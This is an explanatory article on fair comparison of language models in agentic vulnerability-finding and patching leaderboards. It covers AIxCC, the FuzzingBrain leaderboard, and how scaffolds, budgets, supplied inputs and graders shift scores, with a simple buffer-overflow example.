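# Fair comparison of language models on agentic security tasks: one model per run, precomputed analysis, time limits and reproducibility in public leaderboards

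## What these leaderboards measure

A leaderboard for agentic security tasks is a public table that ranks language models by how well they find or repair software vulnerabilities, which are programming errors that an attacker can exploit. The models work as agents, meaning that they read code, run commands and use the results to choose the next step, sometimes for more than an hour. The scores only partly reflect the models' own abilities, and the extent depends on choices the organisers make before any model starts.

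Some of the tasks come from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams were asked to build cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The fourth-placed team then turned the competition's tasks into the FuzzingBrain Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the leaderboard and the team's system.

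### One bug from start to finish

Suppose a small image library stores a caption in each file as one byte for the length, followed by the text. The programmer set aside 16 bytes of memory for the caption and forgot that the length byte can be as high as 255.

```c
int read_caption(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 1 || size - 1 < data[0]) return -1;  /* file too short */
    char *caption = malloc(16);
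    memcpy(caption, data + 1, data[0]);             /* the bug */
    /* ... use the caption, then free it ... */
    return 0;
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_caption(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The lower function is the fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds an input file into the code under test. According to its documentation, LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzing tool, requires little more than a function that takes an array of bytes and does something with them. The harness is named after fuzzing, the practice of running a program on generated inputs until one breaks it, but it works the same way whether a fuzzer, a person or a language model wrote the bytes.

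Suppose the file has 41 bytes, the number 40 followed by forty letters. The program copies forty bytes into a space for sixteen, and the last 24 overwrite whatever is next in memory. An ordinary build may keep running with no visible error. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop it and print a report when an error such as a bad memory access occurs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* catches accesses outside a buffer, use of memory after the program has released it, and several related mistakes, but it makes the program run about half as fast. Here it would stop the program at the copy and print the kind of error (a heap buffer overflow), the size of the write and the chain of function calls that led to it. Much smaller errors also trigger a report, as in Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), where a loop reads one byte past the end of a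 four-item array.

The 41-byte file is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which some benchmarks call a proof of concept (PoC). In Sheng and colleagues' formal definition of the task, a system is given software *S* and a set of harnesses *H*, and must produce a triple (*h*, *san*, *I*), where *h* is a harness from *H*, *san* is a sanitizer, and *I* is an input that triggers an error reported by *san* when run through *h*. The definition does not require an explanation of the bug. AIxCC set the task in two main forms. In a delta-scan, the system received the commit (the recorded change to the code) that introduced the bug, while in a full-scan it received only the whole codebase.

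The agent must next repair the bug. It can fix the caption bug by adding one line before the memory allocation, `if (data[0] > 16) return -1;`, and it submits the patch as a list of changed lines. The grader checks that the patch applies to the source, the patched code compiles, no known PoV triggers an error, and the project's functionality tests still pass.

A patch can stop the known PoVs without fixing the bug. For example, a patch that rejects only captions of length 40 compiles, stops the PoV and passes the tests, but leaves lengths 17 to 39 and 41 to 255 as dangerous as before. A second PoV with one of those lengths would expose the problem, which is why AIxCC tested each patch against the valid PoVs of all teams. A patch that deletes captions altogether stops every possible PoV, so only a test that reads a caption will catch it.

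A PoV also doesn't show that an attack would work against a deployed system. *Antiproof* (2026) treats that separately, as a proof of exploitability. A one-byte overread, for example, can be a real bug but of little use to an attacker. Sanitizers also detect only some kinds of error. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, describes a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let one user delete another user's project because the code never checked who made the request. This flaw involves no invalid memory access, so the benchmark needs a purpose-built check that the project is gone.

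### From labels to running inputs

For years, researchers tested models by showing them a single function and asking whether it was vulnerable, without running any code. *Direction for Detection*, by Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, surveyed 87 highly cited papers on machine-learning vulnerability detection and found that 86% treated the problem as a yes-or-no question and 63% used single functions as both the input and the unit to be labelled. Reported scores on the three most popular datasets showed no clear upward trend over the years.

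The caption bug shows a flaw in the yes-or-no question, because the right answer depends on code that the model never sees. If every caller of `read_caption` first rejected files with long captions, the same function would be harmless. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) drops the usual yes-or-no metrics for this reason. The question also gives credit to a model that correctly guesses "vulnerable" without knowing why.

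*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) sorts these benchmarks into four generations. The first used yes-or-no labels. The second also asked for a description of the defect, but matching a recorded answer did not show that anyone could trigger it. The third required an input that triggered a particular known bug when run. The fourth, in which the paper places its own benchmark, credits any distinct crash. The biggest change came with the third generation, when running the program replaced comparison with a label. This excludes false alarms, which cannot produce a crash, but limits the tasks to bugs that an automatic check can recognise.

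### Model, scaffold and system

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and runs its commands. It determines how much of the codebase the model sees at once, how to handle a badly formed command, what to drop when the conversation grows too long, and when to end the attempt. Many authors call this layer a "harness", which can be confused with a fuzzing harness. A system is one or more models together with a scaffold, tools and computing resources. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is one kind of system.

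FuzzingBrain-Bench gives the model three tools: one returns the task description, one runs shell commands, and one runs a candidate input through the fuzzing harness and returns the output. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used similar tools on GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. The agent browsed the source, used a text search to find the function that reads MNG image files, studied how that function handles memory and built a minimal malformed file that overran a buffer. It then wrote a patch and revised it until all the checks passed. Other runs failed because the agent could not trace the path from input to bug, filled its context window with long files, or tried arbitrary inputs without learning from the results. Some of these failures were due to the model and others to the scaffold, but the final score does not separate them.

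### Five things behind one score

One can write the result of a run as

score = f(model, scaffold, supplied inputs, budget, grader)

where the supplied inputs are whatever the organisers hand over besides the code (a crash report, say, or a list of suspicious functions), the budget is the cap on time, turns, tokens or money, and the grader is the procedure that decides whether a PoV or patch counts. A ranking of models is fair only if the other four are the same for every model, or if someone has measured what their differences do.

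Shi and colleagues varied all five on the same 615 tasks, drawn from bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Unless the table shows otherwise, the agent had to find a bug, prove it and patch it using only the codebase and its build tools, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

| What changed | From | To | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (in the Claude Code scaffold) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% → 10.6% |
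| Scaffold (with Sonnet 4.5) | Claude Code | OpenHands | 10.6% → 5.4% |
| Supplied inputs (with Opus 4.5) | none | a PoC and its crash log | 19.2% → 82.3% |
| Budget (with Opus 4.5) | $10 cap | no cost cap | 19.2% → 34.1% |
| Grader (with Opus 4.5) | patch stops the agent's own PoC and passes the tests | patch must also stop the original PoC | 19.2% → 7.6% |

Swapping one model for another changed the score by 8.6 points, while removing the cost cap changed it by 14.9 and using a stricter grader changed it by 11.6. The jump to 82.3% reflects a change of task, since an agent that starts with a working PoC only has to write the patch, but a reader who sees two benchmarks described as "vulnerability repair" may not notice. These models are about a year old, but the cost cap also affected a newer model's score. On a larger set of 920 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37.9% with the $10 cap and 62.6%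 without it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. Part of their evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a test of general software engineering. The scores of six leading models spanned 4.9 points in a shared scaffold, while the score of one of them, Opus 4.5, changed by 9.5 points between two scaffolds. However, this compares one model's change with the spread of a deliberately narrow group, and in the table above, changing the model had a larger effect than changing the scaffold.

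In security repair, a model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four scaffolds on the same 213 patching tasks, with the same $5 budget and the same grader. The model solved 59.2% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, 58.2% in the open-source OpenHands, 42.7% in Buttercup and 29.6% in RoboDuck. Buttercup and RoboDuck are cyber reasoning systems from the AIxCC final, designed before GPT-5.6 Sol existed.

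Running every model in the same scaffold does not make a comparison entirely fair, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of the PatchBench tasks in Claude Code, its maker's scaffold, and 47.9% in OpenHands. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 4.8 by 2.4 percentage points when each model runs in its own maker's scaffold, and by 10.3 when both run in OpenHands. Neither gap measures the difference between the models independently of the scaffold. *SecProbe* (2026) compared models on 353 security-repair tasks in two scaffolds and found broadly the same ranking in both, although the pass rates shifted. Rankings therefore seem, at least sometimes, to change less than scores when the scaffold changes.

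### Two claims a reader may want

A score is valid if it supports the claim that someone bases on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence that they measured what their makers claimed.

A set of runs can support one claim about an agent without supporting a stronger one. In PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crashing input in 97.2% of tasks. When Shen and colleagues added further crashing inputs and checked that harmless inputs still gave the right output, 59.2% of the patches passed. The higher number supports the claim that the agent can stop a given crash, but not that it repairs 97% of vulnerabilities, however carefully the original check is run.

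People usually consult a leaderboard to find out which model is most capable or which system they should use. To compare models, an organiser runs every model in the same scaffold, or better, in several scaffolds in turn, with equal inputs and budget and no second model to take over when the first one fails. To compare systems, the organiser lets each builder choose the scaffold, combine models and tune everything, and reports success beside price, because that is what the buyer will get. Opus 4.8 scores nine points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands, so a buyer who planned to run it in Claude Code would undervalue it if they read only the OpenHands results.

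*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each benchmark's ranking would hold up under fresh conditions of the same kind. The values ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. The estimates differ, even though they use the same data, because the scaffold's contribution is part of what is being measured when ranking model-scaffold pairs but is error when ranking models.

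Their formula also shows why a longer test does not cure the problem. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking becomes

V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit) / n)

where V(model) is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, V(fit) is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks has dropped out. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, endless tasks would raise the value from 0.148 to 0.153. None of the nine benchmarks concerns vulnerabilities, and each covers only two or three scaffolds, so the exact values should not carry over to security leaderboards. The algebra does carry over: a leaderboard with one scaffold has n = 1, however many bugs its organisers add.

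AIxCC was a contest between whole systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit with the model providers, and could build what it liked. The winner, Atlantis, combined several independent bug-finding modules with eight patching agents. The final standings are good evidence of which team had built the best system for that week and budget, but they provide very little evidence of which language model was best at the work. Comparing models on the same tasks would require removing most of the system around them.

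## How a competition system became a model leaderboard

The FuzzingBrain Leaderboard grew out of a system that a team from Texas A&M University built for AIxCC. The team kept the system's basic method and removed the parts that let it use many models and machines at once. The system relied heavily on those parts in the competition, but they also caused several of its failures.

### FuzzingBrain in the competition

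In a talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, Huang, Sheng and colleagues described a system that ran on about 100 virtual machines, each with 32 to 192 processor cores. When a challenge arrived, one service compiled every fuzzing harness in the project three times, each time with a different sanitizer. The team calls each resulting program a fuzzer, although it mostly used these programs to run input files that a language model had designed. Each fuzzer had its own dedicated worker. A second service identified the functions each fuzzer could reach, and a third removed duplicate results before sending the rest to the organisers.

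The workers ran 23 strategies in parallel, 10 for PoVs and 13 for patches. Each strategy is a script with largely fixed steps. The simplest one for delta-scans sends the model the commit, the harness source code and some advice about the sanitizer, and asks for a short Python program that writes an input file. For the caption bug, that program might write the number 40 followed by 40 letters. The script runs the program, passes the file to the fuzzer and looks for a sanitizer report. If it finds none, it sends the model the fuzzer's output and a summary of the code that ran, and the model tries again. More elaborate strategies ask for five inputs at a time, go through common types of weakness one by one, or have the model rank the reachable functions by how suspicious they look.

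Patching works similarly. The model picks the functions that need to change and rewrites each one in full, and the script then generates the diff. Models often got the line numbers wrong when they wrote diffs themselves. One strategy, XPatch, writes patches without any PoV and checks them by fuzzing the patched program for 60 seconds.

A model inside FuzzingBrain therefore controls less of the process than an agent that selects which files to open and which commands to run. The scripts determine most of the model's input and what happens to its answers.

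Each PoV strategy had a priority list of five models from three providers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. A model had up to five tries by default, and if all of them failed, the script moved on to the next model. The patching strategies had a similar fallback. Falling back makes sense in a competition, where a PoV earns the same points whichever model wrote it. But it is a poor way to compare models, because those further down the list are only tried on tasks that the earlier ones failed.

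In the final, FuzzingBrain found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. It made more than 100,000 requests to language models, according to FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements*. Across the three practice rounds, conventional fuzzing with libFuzzer contributed only one or two PoVs.

### The final and its scoring

The final lasted about 143 hours, according to a study by Zhang and colleagues. Most teams used far less than their $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credit. Five of the seven spent less than a quarter of their model credit, while the winner, Atlantis, spent 59% of its model credit and 87% of its computing budget.

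The organisers issued 53 challenges, of which 48 counted towards the score. The other five came without fuzzing harnesses, so no system could prove a bug in the usual way. Carney counted 28 code repositories in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the organisers' presentation of the results, while Zhang and colleagues counted 24. The difference arises because four of the unscored challenges came from repositories with no scored challenges.

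The rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). For each challenge,

score = AM × (PoVs + patches + SARIF assessments + bundles)

A PoV was worth 2 points, a patch 6, and a SARIF assessment 1. SARIF is a standard format for warnings from static analysis tools, and the systems had to judge whether particular warnings were correct. A bundle, which links results that concern the same vulnerability, earned up to 7 points if the links were right and lost up to 7 if they were wrong.

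The first three kinds of result lost value as time passed. Their points were multiplied by

τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × length of the window)

so that an immediate answer kept its full value and one at the deadline kept half. For PoVs and patches, the window was six hours in a delta-scan and twelve in a full-scan. The accuracy multiplier AM then applied to the whole challenge:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

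where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. The fourth power makes the penalty tiny for occasional mistakes and severe for constant ones. AM is 0.9999 when 90% of submissions are accurate, 0.94 at 50% and 0.68 at 25%.

Suppose a system proves the caption bug 90 minutes into a delta-scan and patches it at the three-hour mark. The PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. A correct bundle of the two adds half their sum, for a total of 9.375. If the system also submitted nine useless patches, only three of its twelve submissions would be accurate, and the total would fall to 6.4.

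A patch counted as inaccurate if it broke the build or left the bug in place, but one that failed only the functionality tests had no effect on r. DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise patches after seeing test results, and that a system might have no way to run the tests itself.

The accuracy multiplier moved Trail of Bits' system into second place, ahead of the system from Theori, a security company. Before the multiplier, Theori had led by 227 points to 220, but only 44% of its submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits. FuzzingBrain, at 54%, lost 13.5 of its 167.2 points but kept its place.

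Much of that loss had little to do with language models. The team traced many of its bad patches to a missing parameter in one function call, which silently disabled the check against known PoVs. FuzzingBrain also submitted nothing after the fourth day. The team never learned why, because most of its logs disappeared along with the virtual machines.

### From competition to leaderboard

For the leaderboard, the team used challenges from AIxCC's three exhibition (practice) rounds and simplified both the system and the scoring.

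| | AIxCC final | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five, with fallback | one, for both PoV and patch |
| Machines | about 100 | one |
| Fuzzers | the system chooses, sometimes from more than 50 | the one that triggers the bug |
| Static analysis | during the challenge | in advance, stored as JSON files |
| Time per challenge | 6 or 12 hours | one hour for PoV and patch together |
| Challenges | 48 scored (32 C, 16 Java) | 36 (16 C, 20 Java) |
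| Points | 2 per PoV, 6 per patch, plus SARIF and bundles, adjusted for time and accuracy | 2 per PoV, 6 per patch |

Using one model per run makes clear which model earned each point. But the leaderboard can no longer show whether two models together would find more than either alone, or how well a system keeps working when a provider's service fails.

The move to one machine made the test affordable for others to repeat and removed faults that could have distorted a comparison of models. In the second practice round, for example, several strategies wrote their input files to the same place under the same name, so a failed attempt could overwrite a working PoV before the system submitted it, and a model could have lost points on a task it had solved. But running many processes reliably for days, which the leaderboard doesn't measure, was a large part of the competition. The systems from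 Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Supplying the right fuzzer changes the task most. In one practice round, the team used up its OpenAI credit and later found that a substantial part had gone to workers whose fuzzers could not reach the vulnerable code, so no input could have worked, however good the model. The problem grows with the size of the project. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 47 harnesses, which would make 141 fuzzers if each were built with three sanitizers.

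To save money in the final, the team stopped using UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects errors such as integer overflows. It used MemorySanitizer, which detects reads of uninitialised memory, only in projects with ten harnesses or fewer. These changes would leave 47 fuzzers for Wireshark. They also risked missing bugs, because some show up under only one sanitizer. An integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d required UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it.

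The leaderboard involves none of these decisions. It provides two of the three parts of a PoV submission, the harness and the sanitizer, so the model has to produce only the input. It also indicates that there is a bug to find, whereas eight of the 48 scored challenges in the final contained no planted vulnerability.

On large C projects, the team's tool for tracing function calls often ran for more than an hour or ran out of memory, which could have used up a model's entire run. The leaderboard now uses stored static analysis, so every model gets the same results almost at once. It therefore does not test whether a system can prepare such an analysis for an unfamiliar project.

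The one-hour limit keeps a full evaluation to at most 36 machine-hours per model, but it excludes bugs that take longer to find. The team had some reason to think an hour was enough, since almost all of its successful PoVs and patches in the competition had come within 20 minutes, but it was then running about 100 machines in parallel. The practice rounds that supplied the challenges also had much longer limits. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), the organisers planned 48 hours per challenge in the first round and 8 or 24 in the second.

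Java accounts for 56% of the challenges chosen for the leaderboard but a third of those scored in the final, so being unusually good at Java helps a model more in the overall ranking than it would with the final's mix. In the final, FuzzingBrain scored the second-highest total for Java PoVs and the second-lowest for C, although its shutdown probably lowered its C total more, because most Java challenges came early.

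Reusing the practice rounds is also risky because the team found and fixed faults in its system during those rounds, while working with the five models on its priority list. Its prompts may therefore suit those challenges and models better than new ones. Testing on new challenges would show whether this matters.

With the simpler scoring, anyone can recalculate a total from two counts, and a provider's slow response on a particular day doesn't lower a score unless the run reaches the time limit. But a model also loses no points for producing many bad patches before a good one. For the caption bug, a PoV and a patch within the hour earn 8 points on the leaderboard, no matter how many failed patches came first. In the competition, extra submissions could reduce the accuracy multiplier, so the team limited FuzzingBrain to five patches per vulnerability when it had a PoV and three when it did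 not. Judging when a result was good enough to submit helped decide second place in the final, but it doesn't affect the leaderboard score.

### Results for eight models

Huang and colleagues presented results for individual models in their DEF CON talk, shortly before they introduced the leaderboard. They ran eight models in FuzzingBrain on 19 delta-scan challenges from nine C and Java projects, whereas the leaderboard has 36 challenges. The last column below applies the leaderboard's 2 and 6 points to each model's counts, for a maximum of 152.

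| Model | PoVs | Patches | Average time (min:sec) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 19 | 18:29 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 19 | 22:03 | 150 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 19 | 25:17 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18 | 19 | 32:58 | 150 |
| o3-pro | 18 | 16 | 39:58 | 132 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 15 | 19:51 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 11 | 28:12 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 | 20:43 | 66 |

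Half the models tie for first place, two points short of the maximum. The test was hard enough to identify the weaker models of mid-2025 but too easy to rank the stronger ones. All the tasks were delta-scans, so the results may not carry over to full-scans. The slides also give a single count per model, with no estimate of how much it would vary across repeated runs. A gap of one patch, such as the one between o3-pro and o4-mini, could easily be chance.

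The competition's time multiplier would have broken the tie by putting GPT-4.1 ahead of Claude Opus 4. With a one-hour window, a result after 18 and a half minutes would keep about 85% of its value, and one after 33 minutes about 73%. This would probably not be an improvement, because the times include building the project, and part of the remaining difference reflects how fast each provider returned text.

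These models are now well over a year old. A newer comparison by OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, used 51 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final and gave each agent three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 found 92% of them at least once, GPT-5.4-mini found 59%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 45%. Vulnerabilities from the competition can still separate models, at least when the models differ greatly in size and price. But OpenSSF ran GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and the two Claude models in Claude Code, so only the Claude models were compared in the same scaffold.

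On its project page, FuzzingBrain describes a leaderboard of about 40 challenges and promises monthly runs with the latest models. The team reports 36 challenges in its technical account. The project's home page, *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching*, also links to the leaderboard. Neither page gives the date of any run. Readers need those dates because a first place from 2025 is little evidence of how the models on sale in late 2026 compare.

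The project page also lists some early findings without supporting numbers, including that some models are better at PoVs and others at patches. The DEF CON results partly support this. The models o3-pro and o4-mini matched the leaders on PoVs but produced three or four fewer patches. No model was strong at patching but weak at PoVs.

### Agreement with the competition

FuzzingBrain claims that the leaderboard's results "correlate well" with the team's experience in the competition, and cites this as evidence that the benchmark measures real-world ability. It doesn't give a correlation coefficient, list the models or explain what it compared.

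Carney's public list of the three models FuzzingBrain used most in the final seems at first to contradict the claim. The three were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. In the DEF CON test, the two Claude models tied for first place and GPT-4o came last.

But a model can be used heavily without doing well. GPT-4o was second on the priority list, so it received every PoV task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed within its five tries. Fallback also inflates the request counts of weak models, because a model that keeps failing makes five requests on a task instead of the one it would make if it succeeded at its first attempt. Carney's list is therefore compatible with GPT-4o being poor at this work, and it neither confirms nor refutes the correlation.

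Checking the claim requires each model's success rate on comparable tasks in the competition. The final probably can't provide this, because logs are missing and the fallback order gave different models different tasks. The team may have had the practice rounds in mind, but the leaderboard uses challenges from those same rounds. Agreement there would show that the simplified system behaves like the original on familiar tasks, but it would be little evidence that it does so on new ones.

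A stronger test would be to run each model alone on the 48 scored challenges from the final, with the original choice of fuzzers and the 6- and 12-hour windows, and compare the ranking with the leaderboard's. If the rankings agreed, the one-hour version would be a quicker substitute for the full task. If they differed, the organisers could restore one condition at a time, beginning with the choice of fuzzer, to find which simplification changed the order.

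## Allowing one model per run

Suppose a system with two models works through ten bugs. Model A goes first and proves six. Model B gets the remaining four and proves two. The system scores eight out of ten, and its log lists six PoVs from A and two from B. B might have proved seven if it had gone first, but there is no way to tell from the log, because B never tried the six bugs that A proved, and the four it did try were probably harder.

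FuzzingBrain's models also used each other's output. According to Sheng and colleagues, one patching strategy continued the conversation from the PoV stage, and another gave the patching model the first analysis from that stage as an expert assessment. If o3 worked out why a program crashed and Claude Opus 4 then wrote the patch, both models deserve some of the credit. When one model does everything, it relies on its own analysis, so a bad analysis can hurt its results on both the PoV and the patch.

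### What the other models did

The fallback list switched to another model when the first had used up its tries, and also when a provider's service failed or hit a rate limit. A leaderboard can't allow either kind of switch, because the score would then include a second model's work.

In some full-scan strategies, FuzzingBrain also used more than one model to rank the functions that an input could reach, and then concentrated on the most suspicious ones. On the leaderboard, a single model must rank the functions and then write the inputs. If it ranks the vulnerable function near the bottom, its remaining attempts go to the wrong code.

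The system also had models vote. When two PoVs caused crashes at different lines, three models compared the crash reports, and the system dropped one PoV if at least two models judged it a duplicate. Three models voted on each SARIF warning in the same way. Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. If each model is right with probability a and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability 3a² − 2a³, which is 89.6% when a is 80%. The leaderboard doesn't score SARIF assessments or penalise duplicates, so removing these votes should hardly change its ranking.

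The number of attempts matters more. With five models making five attempts each, a strategy gets up to 25 attempts at a bug, while with one model it gets five. For the strategy that writes five input files per attempt, the maximum falls from 125 files to 25. Sheng and colleagues do not report raising the cap for the leaderboard. If they did not raise it, a single model scores lower than the full system partly because it gets fewer attempts, regardless of its ability.

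The real difference may be less than fivefold, because each strategy also stopped after 30 minutes by default. Twenty-five attempts in 30 minutes leave an average of 72 seconds for each, including the model's answer and a run of the program. A slow model at the top of the list could use up much of the time before the last models ran.

How much the other models add depends on whether they fail on the same bugs. Suppose each of five models solves 40% of the bugs within its five tries. The list then solves 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, if their failures are independent, but 40% if they all fail on the same bugs. A small test that Sheng and colleagues presented at DEF CON is closer to the second case. Four models tried to locate 14 vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX. Gemini 2.0 Flash located 11, Llama 3.3 70B eight, and DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 70B seven each. Together they located 12, one more than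 Gemini alone. The models are old and the test covered a single project, but it shows why one can't add up the models' separate successes.

### Three designs

An organiser who allows only one model per run still has to choose a scaffold for it. The simplest choice is to use the same scaffold for every model, as the FuzzingBrain Leaderboard does. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also does this, using mini-swe-agent, a small open-source scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. The CyberBench table of 5 November 2026 ranks 48 entries on finding and patching bugs in open-source projects, with Wonder first at 80.36%, GPT-6 Sol at 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon at 77.86%. Because the scaffold is the same, differences between entries come from the models, chance and the providers' refusals, which Vals AI counts as failures.

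Another option is to run each model in the coding agent that its users would normally choose. The end-to-end test in OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* uses this approach and gives every model the same prompts. Gemini, for example, runs in Google's Gemini CLI, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, runs in the open-source agent OpenCode.

The organiser can also accept any system. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In the standard task, an agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the bug, and must write an input that reproduces it. Companies build whatever they like around one or more models and submit the result.

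| Design | Examples | What is equal | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold for all models | FuzzingBrain, CyberBench | scaffold, tasks, grader | Model A does better than model B in this scaffold |
| A suitable coding agent for each model | CRSBench | prompts, tasks, budget, grader | This agent with this model does better than that one |
| Open entry | CyberGym | tasks, grader | Someone has built a system that solves this share of the tasks |

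Only the first of the three kinds of table comes close to ranking models, and even there the result may depend on the scaffold. People often read all three as rankings of models.

### Results with each model in its own agent

OpenSSF's *CRSBench* has 315 real and planted vulnerabilities from 124 C, C++ and Java projects. It accepts fuzzers, language-model agents and combinations of the two under the same resource limits, and passes the PoVs each system finds to the patching stage. The full end-to-end results for the 51 AIxCC vulnerabilities are below. A bug again counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

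| Agent and model | Found | Fixed, of those found | Found and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 (92%) | 42 (89%) | 82% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 43 (84%) | 35 (81%) | 69% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 (61%) | 29 (94%) | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 (59%) | 28 (93%) | 55% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 (45%) | 16 (70%) | 31% |

The agents differ more in finding bugs (45% to 92%) than in fixing them (70% to 94%). But the fixing rates can't be used to rank the agents, because each agent had to fix only the bugs it had found. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 94% of 31 bugs, and Opus 4.6 fixed 89% of 47. The additional bugs Opus found were probably harder on average, so its lower rate doesn't mean it is worse at fixing them.

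OpenSSF ran a separate patching test in which every agent faced the same bugs. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.3% of trials, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in 86.3%. Gemini CLI took about twice as long per trial as the other two and cost the least. A buyer can use these results directly, but they don't show how the models compare, because a weaker model in a better agent could match a stronger model in a worse one.

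As in PatchBench, the gap between two models can depend on the agents they run in. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, another test of agents on security tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.6 points when each model uses its maker's agent, and by 2.9 points when both use Claude Code.

The order of two models can also reverse when the scaffold changes. On Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work, GPT-5.5 scores 0.3 points higher than Claude 5 Fable when each runs in its maker's agent, but 2.2 points lower when both run in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Each score has a margin of error of around two points, so the reversal may be chance, and readers shouldn't make much of which model is first.

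### Scaffolds tuned on older models

A shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others. FuzzingBrain's scaffold dates from 2025, and its basic prompt tells the model not to apologise when it is wrong. The script shortens the fuzzer's output before passing it back, and includes at most 2,000 lines of each modified function. The model has to return whole functions to repair a bug.

These were sensible precautions for mid-2025. A newer model may be able to explore the project on its own, build a debug version and test a theory about the crash, but FuzzingBrain's fixed steps give it few chances to use these skills. Two models that differ mainly in these skills would get similar scores. A model that responds well to the old prompts would have an advantage that may disappear in another scaffold.

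Members of the FuzzingBrain team later measured how much the scaffold matters for patching. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, used 19 Java delta-scan challenges from AIxCC. Each system received the source code, the commit that introduced the bug, a working PoV and the functionality tests. The researchers compared four kinds of system:

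- FuzzingBrain's fixed workflow sends every bug through the same scripted steps.
- In the single-agent system, one model decides when to search the code, edit it or run the tests, using a set of tools made for patching.
- The multi-agent system divides the work into roles such as retrieving code, finding the cause, planning the fix and writing it. After a failure, a further agent reviews what went wrong and sends the work back to an earlier stage.
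- Claude Code, the general coding agent, can also write its own scripts and run them from the command line.

| Architecture | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow (FuzzingBrain) | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not run | 16 of 19 |

Sonnet 4.5 repaired 16 of the 19 bugs when run in Claude Code and 8 when run in the multi-agent system. GPT-5's results hardly changed between systems. Sonnet repaired one more bug than GPT-5 in the single-agent system, two fewer in FuzzingBrain and five fewer in the multi-agent system. With only 19 bugs, gaps of one or two could easily be chance, but Sonnet's drop from 16 to 8 is harder to attribute to chance.

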